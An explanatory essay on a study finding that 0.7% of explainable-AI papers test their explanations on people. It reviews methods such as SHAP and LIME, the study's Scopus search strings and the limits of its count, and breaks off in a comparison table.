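# The finding that 0.7% of explainable AI papers test their explanations on people

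## Explainable AI and the ways of evaluating it

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops methods meant to let people understand how an AI system reaches its outputs. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, examined how often researchers check that these methods work. They searched 18,254 papers and found that 128, or 0.7%, had tested an explanation method on people. They asked researchers to support claims of explainability with tests on the intended users, and reviewers to challenge papers that offer little or no such evidence.

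The complaint is reasonable because explainability is defined by what people can understand. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability, a term many authors use interchangeably with explainability, as the ability to explain a system's workings in terms people understand. They do not think a system needs to be interpretable if its mistakes have minor consequences or if long use has shown that it works, as with a machine that sorts letters by postal code. The need arises when designers cannot write down everything they want from a system. For example, a bank may want its loan model to be fair but be unable to list every form of unfairness in advance, so somebody has to judge the model's reasons.

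### Black boxes

Researchers call a model a black box when people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two causes. Some models are too complicated for anyone to understand. A deep neural network, for example, passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, and few of the numbers inside correspond to reasons a person would recognise. Other models are secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes in more than 130 factors, and its maker does not disclose the formula. Based on the documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand COMPAS if the company published it. Most XAI research concerns complexity, since companies could end the secrecy by publishing their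 models.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the explainable AI programme of the US military research agency DARPA, points out that managers can understand a simple statistical model and defend it to shareholders and regulators, but cannot do this with a deep network. The aim of explaining AI is old. Many AI systems of the 1970s and 1980s could report their goals and strategies in words because they ran on rules that programmers had written by hand, which deep networks do not contain.

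### The main kinds of explanation

Most current methods give post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the fact for models that people cannot read directly. The most common type in practice is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output.

Take an imaginary lender whose model scores each applicant. It starts from 32 points, adds half a point for every $1,000 of yearly income, subtracts one point for every $1,000 of debt and adds 0.2 points for every year of age. The average applicant earns $60,000, owes $20,000 and is 40 years old, which comes to 50 points. A woman of 30 who earns $70,000 and owes $35,000 gets 38, and the lender refuses anyone below 45. For a model that simply adds up its inputs, and whose inputs vary independently, each contribution is the weight times the distance from the average:

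| Feature | Weight | Average applicant | This applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.5 per $1,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 | +5 |
| Debt | −1 per $1,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 | −15 |
| Age | +0.2 per year | 40 | 30 | −2 |

The contributions lead from the average score to hers: 50 + 5 − 15 − 2 = 38.

That formula is the simplest case of SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced for models of any kind. Most models worth explaining do more than add. Suppose the lender's model also takes 6 points off anyone under 35 who owes more than $30,000. The woman's score drops to 32, and the extra 6 points belong neither to her age alone nor to her debt alone. SHAP starts from the average and switches in her real values one at a time, in every possible order. In half the orders debt comes in after age and takes the blame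 for the whole penalty; in the other half age does. Averaging over the orders charges 3 points to each, so debt now stands at −18 and age at −5. (SHAP proper averages the model's output over many values of a missing feature. A single average applicant keeps the arithmetic short.)

The averaging method comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee prove that only this method splits a model's output into a sum of feature contributions that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must contribute zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature matters more. Computing the values exactly is hard for large models, so in practice software estimates them.

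LIME, the other well-known attribution method, explains one prediction at a time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how it deletes random words from an input, or greys out patches if the input is an image, and runs each altered copy through the black box. LIME then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original and allowing only a few features. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. In one test, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME traced its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject, giving people who saw the explanation a reason to distrust the accuracy figure.

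A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Under the first version of the loan model, the woman would have reached 45 with $7,000 less debt or $14,000 more income. Which change is smaller depends on her circumstances, and Rudin raises this as an objection to relying on counterfactuals.

Explanations by example show past applicants who resemble the current one, or the training examples that most influenced the output. Rule-based explanations take the form "if debt exceeds $30,000 and age is under 35, refuse". Generated text explains the output in sentences, often written by the same language model that produced the answer.

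The explanation methods popular in research no longer match those used in practice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 XAI papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Feature attribution was a topic in 18% of the papers, while 31% covered concept-based explanations, which rely on patterns inside a network that match ideas people have. Yet about 71% of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed reported using feature attribution.

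### Models that people can read

Rudin prefers interpretable models to post-hoc explanations wherever the stakes are high. Designers restrict the form of an interpretable model from the start so that people can follow it. One of her examples predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors; otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they are about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules are both the model and its explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model does.

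A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model it explains. Rudin argues that it must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched a complicated model everywhere, people could use the explanation instead of the model. A stand-in model that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases misleads people on the other 10%, with no sign of which cases those are. The argument is strongest against such stand-ins. It is weaker against something like the loan table, which gives a true but partial account of one score, and which Rudin would prefer to give a more modest name, such as a summary of predictions.

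Rudin's alternative may not extend to every kind of model. She finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models on structured data, the kind that fits in a table with meaningful columns. But nobody knows how to build a readable equivalent of a large language model. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for these models.

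A readable format also doesn't guarantee that people will understand an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. Suh and colleagues found that some researchers had skipped human tests because they considered their method explainable by design. They want those methods tested too, since even experts who helped build an explanation method can badly overestimate how well they understand it.

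### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible tests by how closely they resemble real use, and later writers have largely kept their scheme.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task with the system. Doctors, for example, make diagnoses with a system meant to help them diagnose, and the researchers compare their performance with a sensible baseline. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. A recent example is CW-Net, a module for self-driving cars from MIT and the vehicle company Motional. It translates the workings of a car's planning model into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and makes the last stage of the planner use those concepts. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team put it in a real robotaxi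 on a private track, where it helped a safety driver predict what the car would do in surprising situations.

Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people, but with a simplified task. Lay participants cost less than experts and are easier to find, and the experimenter has more control. Participants might choose the better of two explanations or, in forward simulation, predict the model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues showed non-experts LIME explanations of two classifiers and asked them to pick the one that would do better in the real world. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey, singles out this experiment as a good example of human-grounded evaluation. The CW-Net team also ran a human-grounded study online, in which non-experts predicted the car's behaviour in situations recorded on Las Vegas roads.

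Both CW-Net studies reached similar conclusions, but findings from lay people do not always apply to experts. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an MIT study of skin-disease diagnosis in which non-experts tended to trust the AI's advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians more often caught the error. The effect of the explanations also depended on how much people knew.

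Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes an automated metric, such as the number of features in an explanation or the depth of a decision tree. Other metrics check the explanation against the model. In the loan case, a program could set the woman's debt to the average, rerun the model and check that her score rises by the 15 points in the table. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level chiefly where earlier human experiments have shown that the measured property helps people. A count of features is easy to compute, for example, but it is evidence of understanding only if people have been found to understand shorter explanations better. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow this level for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

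### Faithful explanations and understood ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. The loan table is perfectly faithful, but the woman could still misread it. The −15 is the effect of owing $15,000 more than the average applicant, but she might take it as the effect of all her debt and conclude that clearing the debt would raise her score from 38 to 53. Clearing it would actually add 35 points. A program that checked the table against the model would not detect this misreading.

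Researchers at Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people could interpret formal specifications, which are exact logical descriptions of what a system will do. They showed participants the specification of an AI agent's plan in a virtual game and asked whether the plan would succeed. MIT News reported that the participants were right less than half the time.

People can also find a false explanation convincing. During the robotaxi tests, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed it had detected the cyclist. CW-Net's output showed that the planner was not properly configured to detect the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have hit him, and that the emergency brake had stopped the car. If another tool had given "stopped for cyclist" as the explanation, the driver would have had every reason to accept it. Generated text carries the same risk, because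 a language model can write a fluent reason that played no part in its answer. Hosea Siu, who co-wrote the 0.7% study, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news service that natural language and brevity are neither necessary nor sufficient for explainability.

Automated metrics and user studies measure different things. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) makes roughly this distinction, assigning functionally-grounded tests to check whether an explanation reflects the model and human-grounded tests to check whether it is useful to people. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined the functional category more broadly, so it also includes metrics such as brevity, which measures neither faithfulness to the model nor usefulness to people.

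The two questions overlap a little, because an explanation that helps people predict what a model will do must carry some real information about the model. But that information need not be the model's reason. In an example of Rudin's, a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history and never uses race. Race is correlated with both in the data she has worked with, so a stand-in model could reproduce most of the predictions with the rule that the person will be arrested "because they are black". Participants who learned that rule would predict the model's outputs well but be wrong about why it produced them.

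## How Lincoln Laboratory counted the papers

Ashley Suh and her three co-authors wanted to know how many XAI papers that claim to make AI understandable to people support the claim with empirical evidence. Others had asked similar questions about small samples. Suh and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which Miller, Howe and Sonenberg found no empirical testing in any of 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI. Wells and Bednarz later found user testing in 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error. Nauta and colleagues took the largest sample, 300 papers from leading AI conferences, and found that one in five reported an evaluation with users. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news service that her team had expected about 40%, or perhaps 30% if they were pessimistic. That range is near Wells and Bednarz's 32% and well above the other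 two results.

The team wanted to cover every relevant paper in a large database, so software had to do most of the sorting. They spent three months refining the search with Nora Smith, a research librarian and one of the four authors, repeatedly running a draft, checking the results and changing the keywords. Smith told the news service that in an ordinary literature search you can keep trying until you find what you need, but that for a count other people can repeat, "you get one hit, so it needs to be a good one." That one search has to catch the right papers without too many irrelevant ones.

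### What the database contains

The Lincoln Laboratory researchers chose Scopus, a database of abstracts and citations run by the publisher Elsevier, because it covers many fields and includes preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. AI researchers often post preprints because their field moves fast, so a search of only journals and conference proceedings would miss much of their work.

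Scopus holds only some preprints, however. According to Elsevier's help page *What are preprints?*, its coverage starts in 2017 and includes only authors who already have peer-reviewed work in the database. According to the same page, Scopus does not link a preprint to its final version, so a work that exists in both forms can count twice. Upstream, a blog about scholarly publishing, lists seven preprint servers that Scopus covers, including arXiv, the main one for AI research. The list does not include OSF Preprints, where Suh and colleagues say AI researchers also post their work.

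The team decided to exclude review articles, workshop papers and anything not in English. Reviews usually have no new method to test. The other two exclusions narrow the result, and the team lists both as material for later work. But the published search strings contain no term that would remove workshop papers, and Elsevier's guide to Scopus, *How can I best use the Advanced search?*, lists no document type for them, so some may have stayed in as ordinary conference papers. The strings also don't limit the publication year, although Suh and colleagues describe their result as covering the last decade.

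### The two search strings

A search string is the exact combination of words and operators used to retrieve papers from a database. The team used two. One was meant to find all XAI papers, and the other to find the XAI papers that might include a test on people. Scopus has its own notation for such strings, which Elsevier's guide sets out. The libraries of the University of Oulu and the University of Sydney explain the parts of it that control word endings and the distance between words. Five operators do most of the work here:

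| Operator | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TITLE-ABS | Searches titles and abstracts only | Ignores the body of the paper |
| * | Allows any ending | "explainab*" finds "explainable" and "explainability" |
| W/1 | Allows at most one word between two terms, in either order | Finds "AI transparency" and "transparent medical AI" |
| PRE/1 | Allows at most one word between two terms, in the given order | Finds "user feedback" but not "feedback from users" |
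| AND NOT | Removes papers that match what follows | Removes papers with "survey" in the title |

To match the general string, a paper needs either "XAI" in its title or abstract, or a word beginning with "explainab", "understandab", "interpretab" or "transparen" near a term for AI, with at most one word between them. The accepted terms are "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" and "ML". The string also limits results to papers in English and excludes those with "review", "survey" or "overview" in the title, as well as anything Scopus classifies as a review or a conference review.

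The search retrieves papers on "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning", as intended. It also retrieves a legal article on AI transparency that proposes no method, and it misses a paper on "interpretable neural networks" if the abstract uses none of the required combinations. Suh and colleagues expect that a more refined search could produce a smaller collection with fewer off-topic papers.

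The narrower string repeats all of these conditions and adds another. The title or abstract must contain "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user" followed by a word for testing, again with at most one word in between. The words for testing are "test", "trial", "feedback", "interview" and any word that starts with "experiment", "evaluat" or "validat". Scopus finds plurals automatically, so "user interviews" matches too.

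Suppose two research groups each build an explainable AI tool for nurses and try it out on 40 of them. One group writes in its abstract that it did "a user evaluation with 40 nurses". The other writes that "40 nurses worked with the tool, and we recorded their errors". The groups did the same thing, and both papers match the general string, but only the first matches the narrower one. An abstract that mentions "a user study" and uses none of the listed words also fails to match the narrower string, because "study" is not on the list.

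The string can also match papers that tested nothing on people. "Human feedback", for example, often means the ratings that developers use to train a model. An abstract on training an explainable model with human feedback would match even if nobody had looked at the model's explanations. The team therefore had to read the papers that the narrower string returned.

### From 18,254 papers to 128

The general string returned 18,254 papers and the narrower one 253. The team then read the 253 and sorted them by hand.

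| Stage | Papers | Share of all XAI papers found | Sorted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the general string | 18,254 | 100% | Scopus |
| Also contained terms for human testing | 253 | 1.39% | Scopus |
| Were on topic | 237 | 1.30% | The team |
| Tested an explanation method on people | 128 | 0.70% | The team |

The 0.7% is 128 divided by 18,254. The team did not read the 18,001 papers that matched only the general string, and the calculation counts all of them as not having tested an explanation on people.

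The readers next set aside 16 of the 253 papers as off topic because they presented no XAI method. These were reviews of the field that the filter had missed, philosophical arguments about explainability, or summaries of several papers by particular graduate students. Of the remaining 237, 128 included a human evaluation and 109 did not.

The general collection must contain off-topic papers too, so Suh and colleagues checked whether they distort the result. If the proportion of off-topic papers is the same as among the 253, about 17,100 of the 18,254 papers are on topic, and the share with a human evaluation rises only from 0.70% to 0.75%. They also point out that even if the true number of papers with human tests were ten times what they found, the share would be only 7%. The factor of ten is hypothetical, since they did not read a sample of the remaining papers to see how many tests the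 search had missed.

The figures contain two small inconsistencies, neither of which affects the 0.7%. Suh and colleagues divide the 18,254 papers into 13,839 published papers and 4,394 preprints, which add up to 18,233, or 21 too few. They also give the share of on-topic papers with a human evaluation as 54% in their results but 56% in their discussion. The correct figure is 54% (128 of 237).

A bigger difficulty is that neither of the study's two percentages answers its question. Suh and colleagues wanted to know how many of the papers that *claim* human explainability test the claim. They label 253 papers "claims about humans", and 54% of those had tested a method on people. But they found the 253 with the narrower search string, which matches words for testing, such as "user interview", and an author can promise an explanation that any doctor will understand without using one of those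 words. The 54% is therefore the share of papers that had tested a method on people among those whose abstracts suggested they might have. The 0.7% would answer the question only if every paper about explainable or transparent AI made a claim about human understanding. The answer lies somewhere between the two figures, and finding it would require someone to read a sample of the 18,254 papers and note which ones make the claim.

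### How the readers scored each paper

Three people with a background in XAI scored every paper, using a criterion from Miller, Howe and Sonenberg's survey. A paper got a 1 if its authors had run any experiment with people to test the XAI method they proposed, and a 0 otherwise. The three resolved disagreements together.

Miller and his co-authors had also scored papers on whether they drew on the social sciences. Suh and colleagues left that criterion for later work. They found it unclear, for example, which computer science papers should count as relevant sources, and they suspected that a standard from 2017 might be out of date.

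Several reasons for a 0 came up repeatedly. Some authors considered their method explainable by design and saw no need for a test. Others proposed a framework for explainable AI, or a way of evaluating explanations, but did not try it on anyone.

In other papers, people supplied data for training the model or the explanation method but did not judge the result. For instance, a model might learn from doctors' notes and produce explanations in the same vocabulary, without any test of whether doctors can follow them.

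The remaining reason, and the easiest to mistake for a human test, is that some authors compared their explanations with labels that people had made earlier. In a typical comparison, annotators mark the words in a film review that show whether the critic liked the film, and a program calculates how many of those words the explanation also highlights. The annotators contribute to the score but never see the explanation. A high score shows that the explanation picks out the words a person would have chosen, but not that a reader would learn anything about the model from it.

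Most papers without a human test reported how well the algorithm performed and sometimes showed a few examples of its output. Suh and colleagues accept this as circumstantial evidence. They compare an explanation to a signal, which works only if someone receives it and understands it correctly. The sender cannot establish that alone. They apply the same standard to the few models that subject experts helped develop, and want designers to test these on more people than the one or two experts involved.

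The team also checked whether researchers who knew of the earlier criticism by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg behaved differently. Only 11 of the 253 papers cited it. Six of those 11 had a human evaluation, about the same proportion as in the rest. Suh and colleagues conclude that even authors who point to the need for human tests often fail to run them. Eleven papers are too few to establish much, and a citation doesn't show that the authors agreed with the criticism.

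### The quality of the 128 evaluations

A score of 1 meant only that some evaluation with people had taken place. Suh and colleagues thought many of the evaluations were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not give the number of participants, and three more gave only an approximate number. Many did not describe the participants' expertise, education or workplace, or their relationship to the authors, so readers cannot rule out that the participants were colleagues with a reason to judge the work favorably.

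Many of the studies recruited college students, even when the eventual users would be doctors, pilots or cybersecurity experts. Others recruited experts, but only two or three each. The authors acknowledge that specialists are hard to recruit, especially ones who have not worked on the tool. But with three participants, one person changing their mind moves the result by a third, so it would be rash to generalise to a whole profession.

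The questions were often weak too. In many papers, researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, yes or no. The woman in the loan example could sincerely answer yes while believing that clearing her debt would add only 15 points to her score. Other researchers asked participants to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, with grammatical errors or faulty logic. Almost any competent explanation would win that comparison, so winning is little evidence that it helps anyone.

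Suh and colleagues report how many of the 128 papers left out participant numbers, but not how many had each of the other faults. They suggest that their score may need reworking, since a paper can include an evaluation that isn't good. The 128 is therefore a generous count of the sound evaluations among the papers the team read, though the search may have missed other papers.

### The call for testing

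Researchers who claim that an AI system is accurate have to show results, and Suh and colleagues want the same rule for claims that a system is explainable. They compare XAI to medicine, where a drug company would not distribute a new drug without extensive clinical trials, even if biological theory, simulations and experiments on mice had convinced it that the drug worked. They argue that XAI models that may affect high-risk decisions should likewise be tested on their users before release. The comparison suits a tool that is about to go into use better than a first paper on a new method, since drug developers also publish their work on mice, and Doshi-Velez and Kim accept tests without people at that stage.

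Suh and colleagues also answer two common objections, that human participants are biased and that a representative sample is hard to assemble. They reply that both are equally true of the standard datasets researchers use to measure accuracy, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and sets of film reviews and medical exam questions. People chose and labelled the contents of these datasets, with whatever biases they had, and the contents may not match the situation in which a system will work. AI researchers know this and use the datasets anyway, so the authors see no reason to hold human tests to a higher standard. They add that suitable methods clearly exist, because the researchers behind the 128 papers used them.

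Suh and colleagues urge researchers and reviewers to insist on tests with the intended users, with one exception. Some scientists use explanations to discover how a natural system works, and other experts can check the principle they find directly, without testing how well people understand the explanation. Suh and colleagues believe that such papers are a small minority, but did not count them separately, so they remain among the 18,254.

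### From the preprint to the news story

The team posted the study as a preprint in March 2025. The published version, by Suh and colleagues, is dated 25 April 2025, the day before CHI, the main conference on how people interact with computers, began in Yokohama, Japan. The seven-page paper appeared in the conference's category for late-breaking work, and the team calls it a "prequel" to a fuller analysis. One question they want to answer is whether papers at conferences such as CHI include human tests more often than papers at AI conferences.

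At CHI, researchers in medicine and in privacy and security told the team that missing validation was common in their fields too. The team was most struck by a disability studies researcher, who said that developers often test tools for blind people on sighted people wearing blindfolds. Suh told the news service that XAI is in some ways worse, because its researchers rarely show that their systems are explainable, which is their defining property.

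The laboratory's news story brought the study to a wider audience, apparently in January 2026. The story gives the conference date only as "in May", with no year, which is consistent with publication in January 2026 but doesn't confirm it. The story differs from the paper in several places, so any version of the finding quoted from it is worth checking against the paper.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives the number of papers with human validation as 126. The correct number is 128, which appears in the paper's abstract, results and conclusion. It is also the only one that fits the other figures, since 128 papers with an evaluation, 109 without and 16 off topic add up to 253. Either number gives 0.7%.

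The story also begins with the statement that "most explainable AI systems lack human validation". Suh and colleagues counted papers, so their result cannot show what proportion of AI systems anyone has tested. A single tool such as SHAP can appear in many papers, and a company can test a product on its customers without publishing anything. The team searched the titles and abstracts of more than 18,000 papers and read 253, so it did not review all 18,000 in the usual sense.

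The most misleading sentence in the news story concerns the papers that the team did not read. It says that fewer than a dozen of "approximately 1,000 papers that never mention humans at all" provide any validation. This seems to be a garbled version of a sentence by Suh and colleagues, who write that of every 1,000 XAI papers that do not explicitly mention humans, fewer than 8 provide empirical validation. The study did not measure that either. The "fewer than 8" is 0.7% of 1,000, the rate for the whole collection, and all 128 papers behind that rate mention humans or users, because the narrower search string found only papers that do. The team has no figure for the other 18,001 papers. Some of them may well be entirely about people, like the paper on the 40 nurses whose errors the researchers recorded.

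## How far the 0.7% figure can be trusted

The count of 128 papers is a minimum. The readers could remove papers that the narrower search string had picked up wrongly, but they could not recover tests it had missed, so the remaining search errors all make the count too low. The percentage is also less reliable because many of the 18,254 papers in the denominator may have had nothing to test.

### Tests that the search missed

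The narrower search string matches only a few ways of saying that people tried out an explanation. The sentences below are invented examples, each assumed to appear in an abstract that also contains the words "explainable AI".

| Sentence in the abstract | Tested on people? | Found by the string? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In a user study, 60 paramedics predicted the system's output." | Yes | No | "Study" is not among the words for testing |
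| "Participants who saw explanations rejected more of the wrong advice." | Yes | No | "Participants" is not among the words for people |
| "We evaluated the tool with users at two hospitals." | Yes | No | "Users" has to come before "evaluated" |
| "User testing showed that pilots misread the charts." | Yes | No | "Test" has no asterisk, so it does not find "testing" |
| "We trained the model with human feedback and improved its accuracy." | No | Yes | "Human feedback" |
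| "We leave a user evaluation to future work." | No | Yes | "User evaluation" |

The most serious gap is the lack of "user study", a phrase XAI researchers use all the time. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) searched for the same kind of paper using seven terms ("user study", "participant", "human subject", "empirical study", "lab study", "user evaluation" and "human evaluation"). The Lincoln Laboratory string covers the last two. It finds "human subject" only if a word such as "experiment" follows with at most one word in between, and it has no equivalent for the other four.

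The narrower search string can miss even a paper that is entirely about user studies. The abstract of *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) contains the phrase "user studies" six times, but no combination of terms that the string matches. The paper analysed 607 XAI papers that featured user studies. That is nearly five times the Lincoln Laboratory team's 128, though the two totals are not directly comparable because the searches differed.

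The exclusion of review articles causes a smaller error. Both search strings drop any paper with "survey" in the title, which makes sense for literature surveys but also removes questionnaire studies. For example, a paper called "Do radiologists understand AI heatmaps? A survey of 300 doctors" would be left out of the collection.

Better search terms would recover some of these papers, but not those whose abstracts don't mention the test. An abstract has room for perhaps 200 words, and researchers presenting a new method may well use them to explain how it works and how it compares with its rivals. A study with twelve nurses might then appear only in the fifth section of the paper, and finding it would take a full-text search or a person reading the paper.

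Other searches suggest that the search string missed many papers. Rong and colleagues found 97 papers that assessed explanations with people, all from nine conferences on AI and human-computer interaction over five years. It is hard to believe that all of Scopus, with no limit on the year, holds only 31 more. The comparison is inexact because Rong and colleagues accepted studies of existing explanations as well as new ones and used much broader terms for XAI, so some of their 97 papers would not be among the 18,254. Still, a review of a single area also suggests that the string missed many papers. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 user studies, which come from at most 104 papers because 17 papers reported more than one study.

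### Papers with nothing to test

Besides the legal articles, the general string may let in a few papers unrelated to AI, because Scopus ignores capitalization and "ML" is one of the accepted terms. For example, a chemistry abstract that mentions "20 ml transparent vials" matches.

Applied papers are probably a much larger group. An agronomist might predict wheat yields with machine learning, run SHAP to see which weather variables matter most and write "explainable AI" in her abstract. She has not proposed an explanation method, and she is the main reader of the attributions. The team scored papers on whether authors tested the method they proposed, which hardly applies to her, but it would still count her paper as one that failed to test when calculating the 0.7%.

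Suh and colleagues could fairly reply that she relies on SHAP being understandable, and that somebody should have checked. But one good test of SHAP with agronomists might be enough for a hundred papers like hers, just as a doctor who prescribes an approved drug does not repeat its trials. The number depends on how well the test's results apply to other users and tasks. The skin-disease study is a reason for caution, because clinicians and lay people responded differently to the same kind of help. Suh and colleagues leave open a version of this question, asking how to score a paper that builds on an earlier, tested method but does not test its own.

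Other researchers explain models in order to understand them. Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified, 19% dealt with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they are mainly criticizing methods that are supposed to be useful to somebody, not research whose main goal is a scientific understanding of deep learning. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), whose criticism in *Explainable AI* inspired the Lincoln Laboratory count, do not think every XAI paper needs an experiment on people, and they accept automated tests as a valid way to evaluate methods at an early stage. So even in a healthy field, the share of papers that test their explanations on people would be well below 100%.

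*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) contains some evidence on the other side. It cites a finding that 97% of the XAI papers in one analysis said that explanations serve users, while most of them had no user study. It takes the figure from another review and does not give the number of papers, so this is weak evidence. If the figure is roughly right, nearly every paper that presents an explanation method makes the kind of claim Suh and colleagues object to, and the surplus in their collection is mostly papers that present no method.

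The general string also misses a good deal of XAI research. "Explainab*" does not match "explaining" or "explanation", and "interpretab*" does not match "interpreting". The abstracts of the papers that introduced LIME and SHAP contain no combination of terms that matches the string, and neither uses the abbreviation "XAI". Both papers should therefore be missing from the 18,254, even though the LIME paper reports experiments on people. These omissions do not affect the share within the collection, but the share for XAI as a whole may differ, since papers that use the phrase "explaining classifiers" may include user studies more or less often than papers that use "explainable AI".

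### The two defences

Suh and colleagues expected both objections. They answered the first by noting that even ten times as many tests would raise the share to only 7%, but the factor of ten is hypothetical.

A far smaller error would make the paper's title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, false. One per cent of 18,254 papers is about 183, so the share would pass 1% if the search had missed 55 papers that tested their explanations on people. That is one in every 327 of the papers that nobody read. The search string does not match many ordinary descriptions of a user study, so it would be surprising if it had missed so few. The tenfold argument supports the looser conclusion that tests on people are uncommon in this collection.

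The second defence assumes that off-topic papers are as rare in the whole collection as among the 253 that the team read, where they made up 6%. But the 253 are not typical, because each had to contain a phrase such as "user interview" or "human evaluation", which an article on AI law seldom does and one on glass vials almost never does. This filter removed most of the irrelevant papers before anyone started reading, so the 6% is weak evidence of how common off-topic papers are among the other 18,001.

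Researchers who screened unfiltered search results discarded many more papers. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers at twelve leading computer science conferences. After they removed workshop papers and tutorials, 494 papers remained, of which 312 (63%) introduced an XAI method. Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, started with 404 distinct papers. They judged 69 relevant from their titles and abstracts, and only 20 after a full reading.

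Including off-topic papers in the total lowers the percentage. If 63% of the Scopus collection introduced a method, about 11,500 papers would remain and the share would be 1.1%. If only a quarter of the collection belonged there, the share would be 2.8%. For it to reach 20%, all but 640 of the papers would have to be irrelevant, which is implausible. The second defence's conclusion that off-topic papers alone cannot explain the low figure is therefore reasonable, even though its sample is poor.

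Suh and colleagues consider the two errors one at a time, but their effects multiply. If there were four times as many tests and half as many relevant papers as they counted, neither of which is implausible, the share would be 5.6%, eight times the published figure.

### What a sample of 200 papers could settle

Nobody seems to have published a replication or a critique of the 0.7% figure. Suh and colleagues printed both search strings so that others could repeat the search, but a repeat would need a cut-off date, because the strings have none and Scopus keeps growing. Repeating the search would check the team's count, but it would miss every test that the first search missed.

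Reading a random sample of the 18,001 unread papers would be more informative. The corrected share is

(128 + 18,001 × rate among the unread papers) ÷ 18,254

A hypothetical example shows how the correction would work. If someone read a random sample of 200 of the 18,001 unread papers in full and found that 5 tested an explanation on people, the rate would be 2.5%. That would imply about 450 such papers among the 18,001. Adding the 128 already known would bring the total to about 578, or 3.2% of the collection.

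Another sample of 200 might have turned up two or nine instead of five. Wilson's method, a standard way of calculating a margin of error for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of 1.1% to 5.7% for the rate among the unread papers. That means between about 190 and 1,030 missed tests, and a corrected share between 1.8% and 6.3%. The range would be wide, but the sample would be enough to rule out "fewer than 1%".

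Confirming "fewer than 1%" would take a much larger sample. If the 200 papers contained no tests, the same method would still allow a rate of up to 1.9%, and so a corrected share of up to 2.6%. Nobody has sampled the unread papers yet, and somebody would have to read about 1,260 of them without finding a test to lower that limit to 1%.

The readers could also answer the question Suh and colleagues started with, by noting which papers claim that people will understand the explanation. Suppose 80 of the 200 did. That would mean about 7,200 such papers among the unread ones. Adding the 237 on-topic papers the team read, and assuming all of them make the claim, gives about 7,440. If all 578 tests were in those papers, 7.8% of the papers that make the claim would have tested it. The 7.8% is hypothetical too, but reading 200 papers, fewer than the team has already read, would produce a real estimate.

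A quicker check would use the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues list. A librarian could look up which of them match the general string and how many of those also match the narrower one. If the narrower string found only one in five, the 128 would correspond to about 640. This would test the search terms without anyone reading a paper, but it would reveal little about fields that the nine conferences do not cover.

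### Counts by other researchers

Several other teams have counted how often XAI researchers evaluate their methods. The most quoted figure is 5%, from *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018), a broad survey of the field. The results in the table come from the original papers, except the 5%, which comes from later descriptions of the survey.

| Count | Sample | Years | What counted | Result |
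|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 research papers from a workshop's reading list | 1991–2017 | Evaluation with data from human behavioural studies | 4 (29%) |
| Adadi and Berrada | 381 papers | Up to 2018 | Some form of evaluation, which later papers describe differently | 5% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning | 2017–2019 | Any test with users | 8 (32%) |
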